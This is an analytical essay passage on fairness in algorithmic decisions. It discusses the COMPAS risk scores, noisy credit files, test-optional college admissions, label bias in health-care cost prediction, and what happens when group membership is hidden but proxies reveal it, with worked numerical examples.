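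*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) uses the same kind of averaging to show that any two of three standards conflict when base rates differ. The standards require both groups to have the same distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. The exceptions are scores with no predictive value, which can meet the first two, and perfect scores, which can meet the last two. The title refers to a broader theorem that, whenever the groups' data differ, any finite checklist of fairness criteria leaves some other criterion violated. But "criterion" here covers almost any comparison of averages between groups, including many that nobody would care about. So the theorem is a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as proof of fairness, and a weaker reason to think that something unfair remains.

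### COMPAS in Broward County

The COMPAS dispute concerned these same standards. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to later arrest records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above ("medium" or "high") as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its error tables cover 7,214 defendants, including these two groups:

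| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* relied on the last row, predictive parity. The company also complained that ProPublica had ignored base rates and inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as high risk.

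ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, since Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. This is a good answer to the complaint about the cutoff, but the paper's answer about base rates is weaker. It gives likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and concludes that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. The order reverses because the likelihood ratios must be multiplied by the base odds of reoffending, which were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants.

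Later work confirmed much of what each side had said about the data. Chouldechova found that the scores were approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or more, while error rates differed throughout. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

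The identity does not show that the gap had to be this large, or that it was harmless. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. She also calculated the effect of such a gap under a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk score brings the maximum penalty and any other score the minimum. If the two penalties were ten months apart, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not be.

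The data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had correctly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept those who had reoffended. This added 998 reoffenders, about 40% too many, and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts base rates and predictive values, so the first and last percentages in the table are probably too high for both groups. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the mistake cannot affect false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found little change in false negative rates. However, all these figures count arrests instead of crimes, which matters if police catch offenders from one group more often.

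Calibration doesn't prove good faith either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and says he detains anyone with a risk above 30%. In both groups, 20% would reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and labels them all 20%. Every label is accurate on average and he applies the same cutoff to everyone, but the only people he detains are the Black defendants he labels 40%.

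### What separate cutoffs cost

The table below shows how much the reviewer would lose in the three-score example if she used the best rule with equal error rates or the best rule with equal selection rates. Each pair of figures gives X first, then Y.

| Rule | Approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified among approved | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 0.6 | 100, 50 | 70%, 47% | 24%, 9% | 80%, 80% | 150 |
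| Equal true positive rates | 100, 88 | 70%, 70% | 24%, 25% | 80%, 67% | 131 |
| Error-rate balance | 94, 81 | 65%, 65% | 22%, 22% | 80%, 69% | 128 |
| Equal selection rates | 100, 100 | 70%, 76% | 24%, 30% | 80%, 65% | 125 |

All three alternatives lower Y's cutoff to 0.5. The reviewer loses 0.5 on average for each extra Y applicant she approves, which accounts for most of her lost payoff. Because the score takes only three values, two of the rules also need a lottery. To equalize true positive rates, for example, she approves 38 of the 50 Y applicants who score 0.5 and refuses the other 12, who look exactly the same to her. Error-rate balance also requires her to refuse six X applicants who score 0.8. Equal selection rates overcorrect, giving a qualified Y applicant a better chance of approval than a qualified X applicant.

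When the number of loans is fixed, other applicants bear part of the loss. If the reviewer can make only 150 loans and must approve 75 from each group, 25 Y applicants with a 50% chance of repaying replace 25 X applicants with an 80% chance.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how requiring more equal treatment of racial groups would affect detention and violent crime in Broward County. They built their own risk model for 3,377 defendants, left race out of it, and considered rules that would detain 30% of them. A single cutoff would detain 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white defendants. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white. Requiring equal detention rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released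 under the single cutoff. The corresponding figures for equal false positive rates are 7% and 14%. A milder requirement, equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, would increase violent crime by an estimated 4%.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to compare the profits of a lender with a cutoff of 82% under four rules. One cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the highest profit the lender could make with a separate cutoff for each race. Equal true positive rates earned 92.8%, error-rate balance 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. The single cutoff would have earned 100% if the scores had been perfectly calibrated for every race. Profit fell much more between equal true positive rates and full error-rate balance than in the three-score example, so the cost of a standard in one population is a poor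 guide to its cost in another.

Canetti and colleagues suggest postponing some decisions instead. In the three-score example, the reviewer could pass 50 of the X applicants who score 0.8 and 50 of the Y applicants who score 0.2 to a second reviewer. That leaves 50 people at each score in both groups, so any single cutoff gives equal selection rates, equal error rates and full predictive parity. But the second reviewer receives X applicants who are 80% likely to be qualified and Y applicants who are 20% likely to be. Unless she can get much better evidence, her decisions will show the same inequality. The approach makes most sense when the institution can afford a better but expensive procedure, such as a long interview, for a quarter of applicants.

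### How far the conflict holds in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which few institutions need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations of rates that satisfy the identity within those limits, even with base rates almost 20 points apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets to argue that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

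The three-score example partly supports them. The reviewer can meet all three five-point limits by approving 76 of the X applicants who score 0.8, all 50 of the Y applicants who score 0.8, and ten of the Y applicants who score 0.5. Her payoff is then 121, which is about the most she can get from any rule that meets the limits, but less than she gets from any rule in the table. She has to turn away 24 X applicants only because approving them would unbalance the rates. Approximate fairness on every measure is possible here, but it lowers her payoff more than exact fairness on one measure does.

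The results Bell and colleagues got on real data are also better than a working lender could expect to match, because they used the true outcomes to search for a set of people whose selection would meet the limits without lowering predictive value. Even if such a set exists, a lender who doesn't yet know who will repay may have no way of finding a function that selects it. A failed search is therefore more informative than a successful one. On a Ukrainian school test in German, with base rates of 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones, no selection of any size worked. For long commutes in New York, some selections worked, although the largest gap between racial groups was slightly bigger, at 69% against 49%. The identity helps explain this, because it depends on the ratio of the base odds and not on the difference between base rates. The odds differ by a factor of almost four in the first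 case and about 2.4 in the second.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The disagreement is about how much approximation is acceptable. Smola and Smola derive the best trade-off for approximately fair data features, and find that the more base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive power. A five-point tolerance may be enough for a lender whose groups have base rates of 45% and 50%, but may be of little use if the rates are 5% and 20%.

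Separate cutoffs can also fail when they are set using too little data. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the same cutoff-adjusting software to eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Where groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, the adjustment reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, it increased the disparity in 3 of 4. The five failures among the large disparities all reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs using data the model had not been trained on. An institution whose selection rates are already nearly equal could make them less equal by trying to close the remaining gap.

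## Checking how well each group is measured

Even when base rates are equal, a reviewer with a group-blind payoff can approve half of one group and nobody from the other if her evidence about the second group is poor. For one group, the signal she sees before deciding may be noisier, or the later record of who was qualified may be wrong more often. More data about applicants can fix a noisy signal but does little about a faulty record, because the extra data only help her predict the faulty record more accurately.

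### Noise under a strict and a lenient cutoff

Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the signal is correct for 80% of X applicants and 60% of Y applicants. These figures come from Patty and Penn's hiring example, in which the employer hired only men. The table shows what happens to 100 applicants from each group at three cutoffs.

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Posterior | Cutoff 0.7 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.3 |
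|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, positive | 50 | 40 | 80% | approve | approve | approve |
| X, negative | 50 | 10 | 20% | reject | reject | reject |
| Y, positive | 50 | 30 | 60% | reject | approve | approve |
| Y, negative | 50 | 20 | 40% | reject | reject | approve |

The reviewer approves half of X at every cutoff. She approves nobody from Y at the strict cutoff, half at the middle one and everyone at the lenient one.

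Before the reviewer sees any evidence, every applicant has a 50% chance of being qualified. The signal moves that chance by 30 points in group X but only 10 in group Y, so she treats Y applicants much like people she knows nothing about. A strict reviewer refuses Y applicants whatever their signal, including the qualified ones, and a lenient reviewer approves them all, including the unqualified ones.

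Whether a cutoff is strict in this sense depends on the group's base rate. A cutoff of 0.3 is lenient if half the group is qualified, but strict if only 20% are. Noise can therefore help one group and hurt another at the same cutoff.

Noise lowers the reviewer's own payoff in both cases. With b = 3 and c = 7, which give the cutoff of 0.7, she earns 50 from the X applicants and nothing from the Y applicants. With b = 7 and c = 3, she earns 250 from X and 200 from Y. Even at the middle cutoff, where she approves half of each group, a qualified X applicant has an 80% chance of approval, compared with 60% for a qualified Y applicant.

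In these examples the reviewer reads the same signal differently depending on the group, but outcomes can differ even when she doesn't. Patty and Penn also describe a test with three possible results: certainly qualified, certainly unqualified and inconclusive. If half of each group is qualified, and the test is conclusive for 60% of X applicants but only 20% of Y applicants, an inconclusive result leaves the probability of being qualified at 50% in both groups. Each result then implies the same probability for both groups, so knowing an applicant's group doesn't help the reviewer. At a cutoff of 70% she approves 30% of X and 10% of Y. At a cutoff of 30% she approves 70% of X and 90% of Y. Approval rates differ even though her payoff is group-blind, her rule is group-unaware and the base rates are equal.

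Patty and Penn prove that she can't fix this by treating inconclusive results differently in the two groups. Whatever she does with them, the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of unqualified people she refuses) add up to 1.6 in X and 1.2 in Y, so the groups can't have the same error rates. Full predictive parity is also impossible. The proof assumes that she always acts on a conclusive result. She could meet both standards if she ignored a random two thirds of X's conclusive results, but that would make her evidence about X as bad as her evidence about Y without making any Y applicant better off.

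### The bell-curve version

Many signals are continuous scores, and for these the reviewer's estimate is Edmund Phelps's weighted average from the first section. Suppose true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal equals true quality plus random noise with variance v. The signal's reliability r is the share of its variance that comes from true quality, which is 1/(1 + v). This is also the weight w in Phelps's formula. If v is 0.25 in X and 1 in Y, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5.

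Approving someone of quality q earns the reviewer q − 1, so she approves people whose expected quality is at least 1. Since the group average is 0, her best estimate of an applicant's quality is r × signal. An X applicant therefore needs a signal of at least 1.25 to be approved, and a Y applicant needs at least 2.

The share she approves follows from the spread of her estimates. Signals have a variance of 1 + v, or 1/r. Multiplying every signal by r multiplies the variance by r², which leaves r. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √r, which is 0.89 in X and 0.71 in Y, and the bar is 1/√r standard deviations above the mean:

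- in X, 1/0.894 = 1.12 standard deviations, with 13% of the curve above it;
- in Y, 1/0.707 = 1.41 standard deviations, with 8% above it.

Now suppose she skips the correction and approves everyone whose raw signal is at least 1. Raw signals have a standard deviation of 1/√r, so the bar is √r standard deviations above the mean. This is 0.89 in X and 0.71 in Y, so she approves 19% of X and 24% of Y. With perfect signals she would approve 16% of each group. Noise now helps Y because it pushes more people of ordinary quality over the bar.

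| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at a bar of 1, corrected | 13% | 8% |
| Average quality of those approved | 1.45 | 1.32 |
| Approved at a bar of 1, raw | 19% | 24% |
| Average quality of those approved | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| Approved at a bar of −1, corrected | 87% | 92% |
| Approved at a bar of −1, raw | 81% | 76% |

A lower bar reverses both patterns (last two rows). So we can predict which group unequal noise will favour only if we know how strict the reviewer is and whether she corrects for noise. The raw rule is also a mistake by her own standards, because the Y applicants she approves under it average 0.92, below her bar.

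Under the raw rule, Y's best applicants are less likely to be approved than equally good applicants from X. An applicant of quality 2 has a 98% chance of approval if she belongs to X and 84% if she belongs to Y. Under the corrected rule, her chances are 93% and 50%. The extra Y approvals that may make the raw rule look generous to Y go to weaker applicants.

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) prove general versions of several of these results in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, for a selective college that corrects for noise. Although the groups are identical to begin with, the college admits fewer students from the group it measures worse, and those students have lower average ability than the others it admits. The corresponding averages in the table are 1.32 and 1.45. Someone who compared only the approved applicants might wrongly conclude that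 Y applicants are less able.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish noise from bias. If recommendation letters underrate every Y applicant by five points and the college knows it, the college can add five points. It can't correct noise this way, because it doesn't know which letters are too high and which are too low.

Selection matters here too. If the reviewer hired everyone and paid each person their expected quality, average pay would be equal, because her estimates average 0 in both groups. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain extended Phelps's model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). They produced a gap in average pay by assuming that employers dislike risk. A cutoff produces a gap without that assumption.

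### Noisy credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the problem in American mortgage lending. They linked the anonymized credit reports of 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Lenders never find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants, including refused ones, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

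They measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

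One possible explanation is that a single model for everyone fits the majority best. Patty and Penn quote Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth's example of a model that predicts college success from SAT scores. If only the majority hires tutors and retakes the exam, the same score means different things in the two groups, and a model that minimizes total error will fit the larger group better. Blattner and Nelson tested this explanation for credit. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report, then tried a separate model for each group and a model that gave both groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

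Differences in people's credit reports explained much more. The number and types of accounts, the length of the credit history and past defaults together accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes future defaults harder to predict. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often miss, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict in minority groups.

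To find out how much the noise hurt applicants, they built a bell-curve model of a lender who corrects for the noise. The model required an estimate of how much lenders could tell about applicants, which they got using the timing of bank examinations. Regulators periodically examine how much banks lend in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The default rate on these extra loans shows how risky borderline applicants are. If lenders knew almost nothing, borderline borrowers would default about as often as other borrowers. The larger the difference in default rates, the more lenders must know.

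In the model, the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders refusing fewer people who deserved a loan.

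For low-income applicants, the same improvement would raise approvals by only 0.8 points. One reason is that better scores would also identify applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The low-income estimate is also less reliable, because the bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to this group. All these figures are based on the assumptions that applicants' actual default risk stays fixed and that lenders compete until they just break even. They are estimates of what better information alone could do, not forecasts of what would happen if lenders started using a new score.

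Noisy credit files can also stay noisy. If lenders refuse someone because her file is thin, she doesn't get the loan that would have added to it. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit may therefore cause unequal information later, even if no lender is prejudiced.

### Test scores in college admissions

A college usually has several signals about each applicant. In Garg and colleagues' model, the precisions of independent signals add up, where a signal's precision is 1 divided by its noise variance. In the bell-curve example, precision is 4 in X and 1 in Y. Adding an exam with a precision of 4 in both groups brings the totals to 8 and 5. Reliability is precision / (1 + precision), so it rises to 0.89 and 0.83, and the share who reach the bar of 1 becomes 14.4% in X and 13.7% in Y. If the college then dropped the exam, the shares would fall back to 13% and 8%. Y would lose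 much more than X because the college's other signals are less precise for Y.

That calculation assumes that everyone can take the exam. If the college requires it, Y applicants who can't take it can't apply. Requiring the exam then gets more Y applicants in only if at least 58% of them can take it, since 58% of 13.7% is about 8%. Garg and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Hyman that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college, another five would score that well but take neither the SAT nor the ACT, so about two thirds of these students take an exam. In this example, that is enough for the requirement to get more Y applicants in, though it still excludes a third of the qualified students.

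Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists when the number of places is fixed. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from each group, but it may raise or lower the number admitted from the badly measured group. In simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved every measure they considered, and others in which it made every measure worse.

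Evidence from Dartmouth College supports the case for testing. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, compared two years in which Dartmouth required test scores with two in which it made them optional. Among students who enrolled, test scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, while high school grades explained 9%. The relationship between test scores and first-year grades was about the same for less advantaged students, including those from poorer neighbourhoods, those from struggling schools and those whose parents had not been to college. High school grades may predict less partly because Dartmouth's applicants averaged about 3.85, so their grades differed little.

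When scores were optional, 46% of applicants withheld them. Sacerdote and colleagues could see about 5,000 of the 26,000 withheld scores, because many students had sent theirs to Dartmouth before asking it not to use them. Among less advantaged applicants who scored at least 1420 out of 1600, Dartmouth admitted 10.2% of those who reported their scores and 2.9% of those who didn't. The students who reported may have had other strengths that explain some of this difference. But a difference would also be expected if a college knew little about these students' schools and needed other evidence to tell who was exceptional.

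The University of California (UC) is a less clear case. In 2020 a university task force found that test scores predicted performance better for underrepresented students than for others, and recommended keeping the tests. UC's governing board, the Regents, dropped them anyway. Zinshteyn (2026), in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*, reports that the declines the task force had feared did not happen. More students now return for a second year, and average first-year grades have risen since 2021. But about 3,000 current and former professors have signed open letters asking UC to bring back the tests, saying more of their students have weak math and writing skills. According to LAist's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026), the university plans to finish a review by June 2027. Rothstein (2026), in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, says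 the decision should reflect UC's role as a public university, which differs from that of the Ivy League colleges that again require tests.

Neither side's evidence shows whether the university now measures some groups worse than others. Averages can rise while admissions officers get worse at recognizing the best applicants from unfamiliar schools. First-year grades may also have risen because professors grade more generously. A better test would compare how well the university's ratings predicted applicants' later results within each group, before and after 2020.

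### Finding unequal noise and reducing it

A calibration check won't reveal unequal noise. The posteriors in the first example (80% and 20% in X, 60% and 40% in Y) are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but they are less spread out in Y. If calibrated scores have the same average in two groups but cluster more tightly around it in one, the reviewer learns less from them about that group's members.

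An institution can also compare AUCs, which are 0.8 for X and 0.6 for Y in that example. It should include refused applicants if it can find out anything about how they fared, because approved applicants are not a random sample. A lower AUC can mean either that the group's signal is noisier or that its members are more alike and therefore harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson found that true default risk varied less among minority and low-income applicants, which is one reason they needed a model to isolate the noise.

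The next step is to compare the cutoff with each group's base rate, which shows whether the noise is likely to help or hurt that group. Training a separate model for each group can then show whether the accuracy gap comes from the model or the data. If the gap closes, a better model will help. If it remains, as it did with credit reports, the institution probably needs more or better information about the people it measures badly.

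The additional information can be simple. A lender could look at rent payments, for instance, and a college could give applicants from unfamiliar schools a second exam. In the bell-curve example, three more independent readings as good as the first would raise Y's precision from 1 to 4, equal to X's. By contrast, in Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender who used only credit scores, ignoring home equity, income and everything else, would widen the gap in mistaken refusals.

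A reviewer with a group-blind payoff has some reason to pay for better evidence, but often not enough. Per 100 Y applicants, she earns 2.5 from evidence with reliability 0.5 and 5.9 from evidence with reliability 0.8, so she would pay up to 3.4 for the improvement. That figure doesn't include the value of approval to the qualified applicants she now refuses, so a regulator or charity may have good reason to pay for evidence that she wouldn't buy.

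### When the recorded outcome is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer eventually learns who was qualified, at least among the people she approved. In practice, she sees a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. A lender sees reported defaults, an employer sees supervisors' ratings and a court sees arrests. Computer scientists call the outcome that a model learns to predict its "label", and they call the problem that arises from using a proxy as the label "label bias".

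Suppose an employer gains 2 from hiring someone whose supervisor later rates her as good, and loses 3 from hiring anyone else. Unqualified people always get bad ratings. Qualified people get good ratings 90% of the time if they belong to X but only 70% of the time if they belong to Y, perhaps because supervisors overlook some of Y's work. The employer's payoff is the same for any two people with the same rating, so it is group-blind in form. But the value of hiring a qualified person depends on the group:

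- in X, 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5;
- in Y, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5.

Hiring an unqualified person costs 3 in both groups. By the usual cutoff formula, the employer should hire an X applicant if she is at least 67% likely to be qualified (3/4.5), but a Y applicant only if she is at least 86% likely (3/3.5). An employer who disliked group Y, and therefore valued a qualified Y worker at 0.5 instead of 1.5, would make the same decisions.

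An ordinary audit would miss this, because the auditor would use the same ratings. Suppose a hiring program's score is calibrated to the ratings, meaning that it correctly predicts the chance of a good rating in both groups, and the employer applies a single cutoff of 0.6. An applicant who scores 0.6 is still 67% likely to be qualified if they are from group X and 86% likely if they are from group Y. Better data about applicants would help the program predict ratings but would not change this gap.

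### Health-care costs in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used the prediction to measure how sick the patient was. Cost is convenient to predict because insurers and hospitals record it for everyone, and by some measures of accuracy it was a good proxy for health.

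Unequal access to care meant that health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients. Suppose X patients with a certain illness cost $10,000 a year, and equally sick Y patients cost $7,000 because they see doctors less often. A program that offers help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000 will choose these X patients and miss the Y patients. If Y's costs are always 30% lower, the program will pick a Y patient only if she is at least as sick as an X patient who costs almost $12,900. This can happen even if the program has no data on group membership and its cost predictions are perfect.

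The real program had the same effect. At a given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the company that made the program. When they changed it to predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%. The change required no quota or separate cutoff.

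Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the health system wanted. An insurer that cared only about its spending would value a dollar saved the same in either group, so its payoff would be group-blind in substance as well as form. Objecting that this is a bad goal for a health program is different from objecting that the program pursued its goal badly. Illness may not be the ideal target either. Lecture slides on the study from MIT OpenCourseWare note the key assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments, while some less sick patients could avoid a crisis.

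### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but tools like COMPAS learn from arrests. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups or create one that doesn't exist.

Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, X and Y, will reoffend. In both groups, a tool labels as high risk 28 of the 40 who will reoffend and 12 of the 60 who won't, so it meets all the standards of fairness. Police arrest half of X's reoffenders and three quarters of Y's, regardless of what the tool predicted. An auditor who counts defendants as reoffenders if and only if they are arrested gets the figures in the last two columns.

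| | True figures, both groups | Recorded, X | Recorded, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Reoffend, among those labelled high risk | 70% | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The tool now appears too harsh on X, since high-risk X defendants are arrested less often than high-risk Y defendants. If the vendor responds by calibrating the scores to arrests, it will harm Y, the group police already watch more closely. A defendant who is 60% likely to reoffend would then score 30% in X and 45% in Y. This calibration would require the defendant's group, or something that reveals it, such as a neighbourhood or a long record of minor arrests.

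It is harder to say how much of the gap in Broward County this explains. If Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones to produce the arrest rates in ProPublica's data. That ratio is conceivable for drug possession, where arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search. It is less plausible for crimes that victims usually report, such as robbery, although police may still solve some victims' cases more often than others. A risk tool that predicts only violent crime therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

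### Finding a better target

To test for a bad proxy, you need a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the first one's errors. You then compare that second measure between people from different groups who have the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing signs of illness among patients with equal predicted costs. An employer could ask experienced staff to regrade a sample of work without knowing who did it. If good work originally got bad ratings more often when it came from group Y, the employer should not train a hiring program on those ratings.

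It also helps to ask who creates the record and what must happen before an outcome enters it. A health-care cost is recorded only if a patient gets care, and an arrest only if police find a suspect. A default appears in a credit report only if the lender reports it. Differences between groups at any of these steps can distort the target even when every entry is accurate.

The best remedy is usually to predict something closer to the outcome that matters, even if it costs more to record. A health system might measure blood pressure or count active illnesses, and an employer might test new staff on standard tasks. If the institution can't change the target but knows how the errors differ between groups, it can correct its estimates. In the supervisor example, dividing the predicted chance of a good rating by 0.9 for X and by 0.7 for Y gives the true chance of being qualified. The employer could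 then apply one cutoff to the corrected figures, but it would need to know each applicant's group to calculate them.

Nobody knows the right correction for arrest data, because there is no complete record of who committed which crimes. A court can still repeat its calculations with several plausible arrest rates for each group. If a defendant stays above the cutoff under all of them, errors in the arrest data are unlikely to have decided his case. If he is above it under some rates and below it under others, the risk score alone is a weak reason to detain him.

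## Deciding whether to hide group membership from the decision maker

Correcting biased ratings or arrest records requires someone to know each person's group. Many institutions instead remove group membership from the file, hoping that reviewers will then treat everyone alike. This can restrain a reviewer who dislikes one group. A reviewer with a group-blind payoff has no such dislike, so hiding the group affects her decisions only by taking away evidence. Without that evidence, she may approve more members of the weaker group, or she may only refuse more people outside it.

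### The running example with the group hidden

In the running example, 50 of the 100 X applicants and 20 of the 100 Y applicants would repay. If the reviewer can't see group membership, a good report means a 68% chance of repayment. With b = 2 and c = 3, her cutoff is 60%, so she approves everyone with a good report, which is 50% of X and 32% of Y. These approvals match the first section's table, so the two groups have equal error rates but unequal predictive values.

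When the reviewer could see each applicant's group, she approved only the 50 X applicants with good reports and earned an average of 0.25 per applicant. With the group hidden, she also approves 32 Y applicants, who lose her 16 in total, and her average falls to 0.17. A reviewer with accurate beliefs can't gain from knowing less, because she could always ignore the extra information.

With b = 3 and c = 7, the cutoff is 0.7 and a 68% chance of repayment is no longer enough, so she approves nobody. Fifty X applicants, 40 of whom would have repaid, lose their loans, and no Y applicant gains one. Her average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0. Nobody is better off, even though both groups now have the same selection and error rates.

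The effect of hiding the group depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | She approves, group shown | She approves, group hidden | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | everyone | everyone | none |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | all of X, Y positives | everyone | 68 Y applicants gain |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | all of X, Y positives | all positives | 50 X applicants lose |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | all positives | all positives | none |
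| 0.50 to 0.68 | X positives | all positives | 32 Y applicants gain |
| 0.68 to 0.80 | X positives | nobody | 50 X applicants lose |
| Above 0.80 | nobody | nobody | none |

Here, hiding the group never causes a Y applicant to lose a loan, because pooling the groups raises the reviewer's estimate for Y and lowers it for X. How much each estimate changes depends on the groups' relative sizes, and a group with a low base rate gains most when it is much smaller than the other. If Y applicants were a tenth of the total, a good report would mean a 78% chance of repayment, and the reviewer with a cutoff of 0.7 would approve everyone who had one.

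All this assumes that the reviewer knows the base rates. Suppose half of each group would repay, but she wrongly believes that only 20% of Y would. If she can see group membership, she refuses all the Y applicants with good reports, although 80% of them would have repaid. If she can't, she approves everyone with a good report, and her total payoff doubles from 50 to 100. So hiding group membership can benefit a reviewer with a group-blind payoff and a false belief, although she would probably object to it.

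### What the rest of the file reveals

Removing group membership from a form achieves little if the remaining answers reveal it. Inputs that reveal it are called proxies. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* lists postal codes, job histories and spending patterns as proxies for race in credit scoring, and universities and extracurricular activities as proxies for sex in hiring. A language model may also infer a person's group from the wording of an application.

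Suppose the reviewer can't see an applicant's group but can see whether the applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. The north is home to 80% of the X applicants and 20% of the Y applicants, and the rest live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to repay. A good report now means a 76% chance of repayment in the north, where most applicants with good reports are from X, and a 58% chance in the south, where most are from Y. The reviewer's cutoff is 0.6, so she approves the northerners with good reports and refuses the southerners. As a result, she approves 40% of X and about 6% of Y.

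The address does not help predict repayment once the group is known, but it undoes most of the effect of hiding the group. It also creates a new inequity. Ten X applicants with good reports live in the south, and the reviewer refuses them because most of their neighbours are from Y. She would have approved them if she had seen their group.

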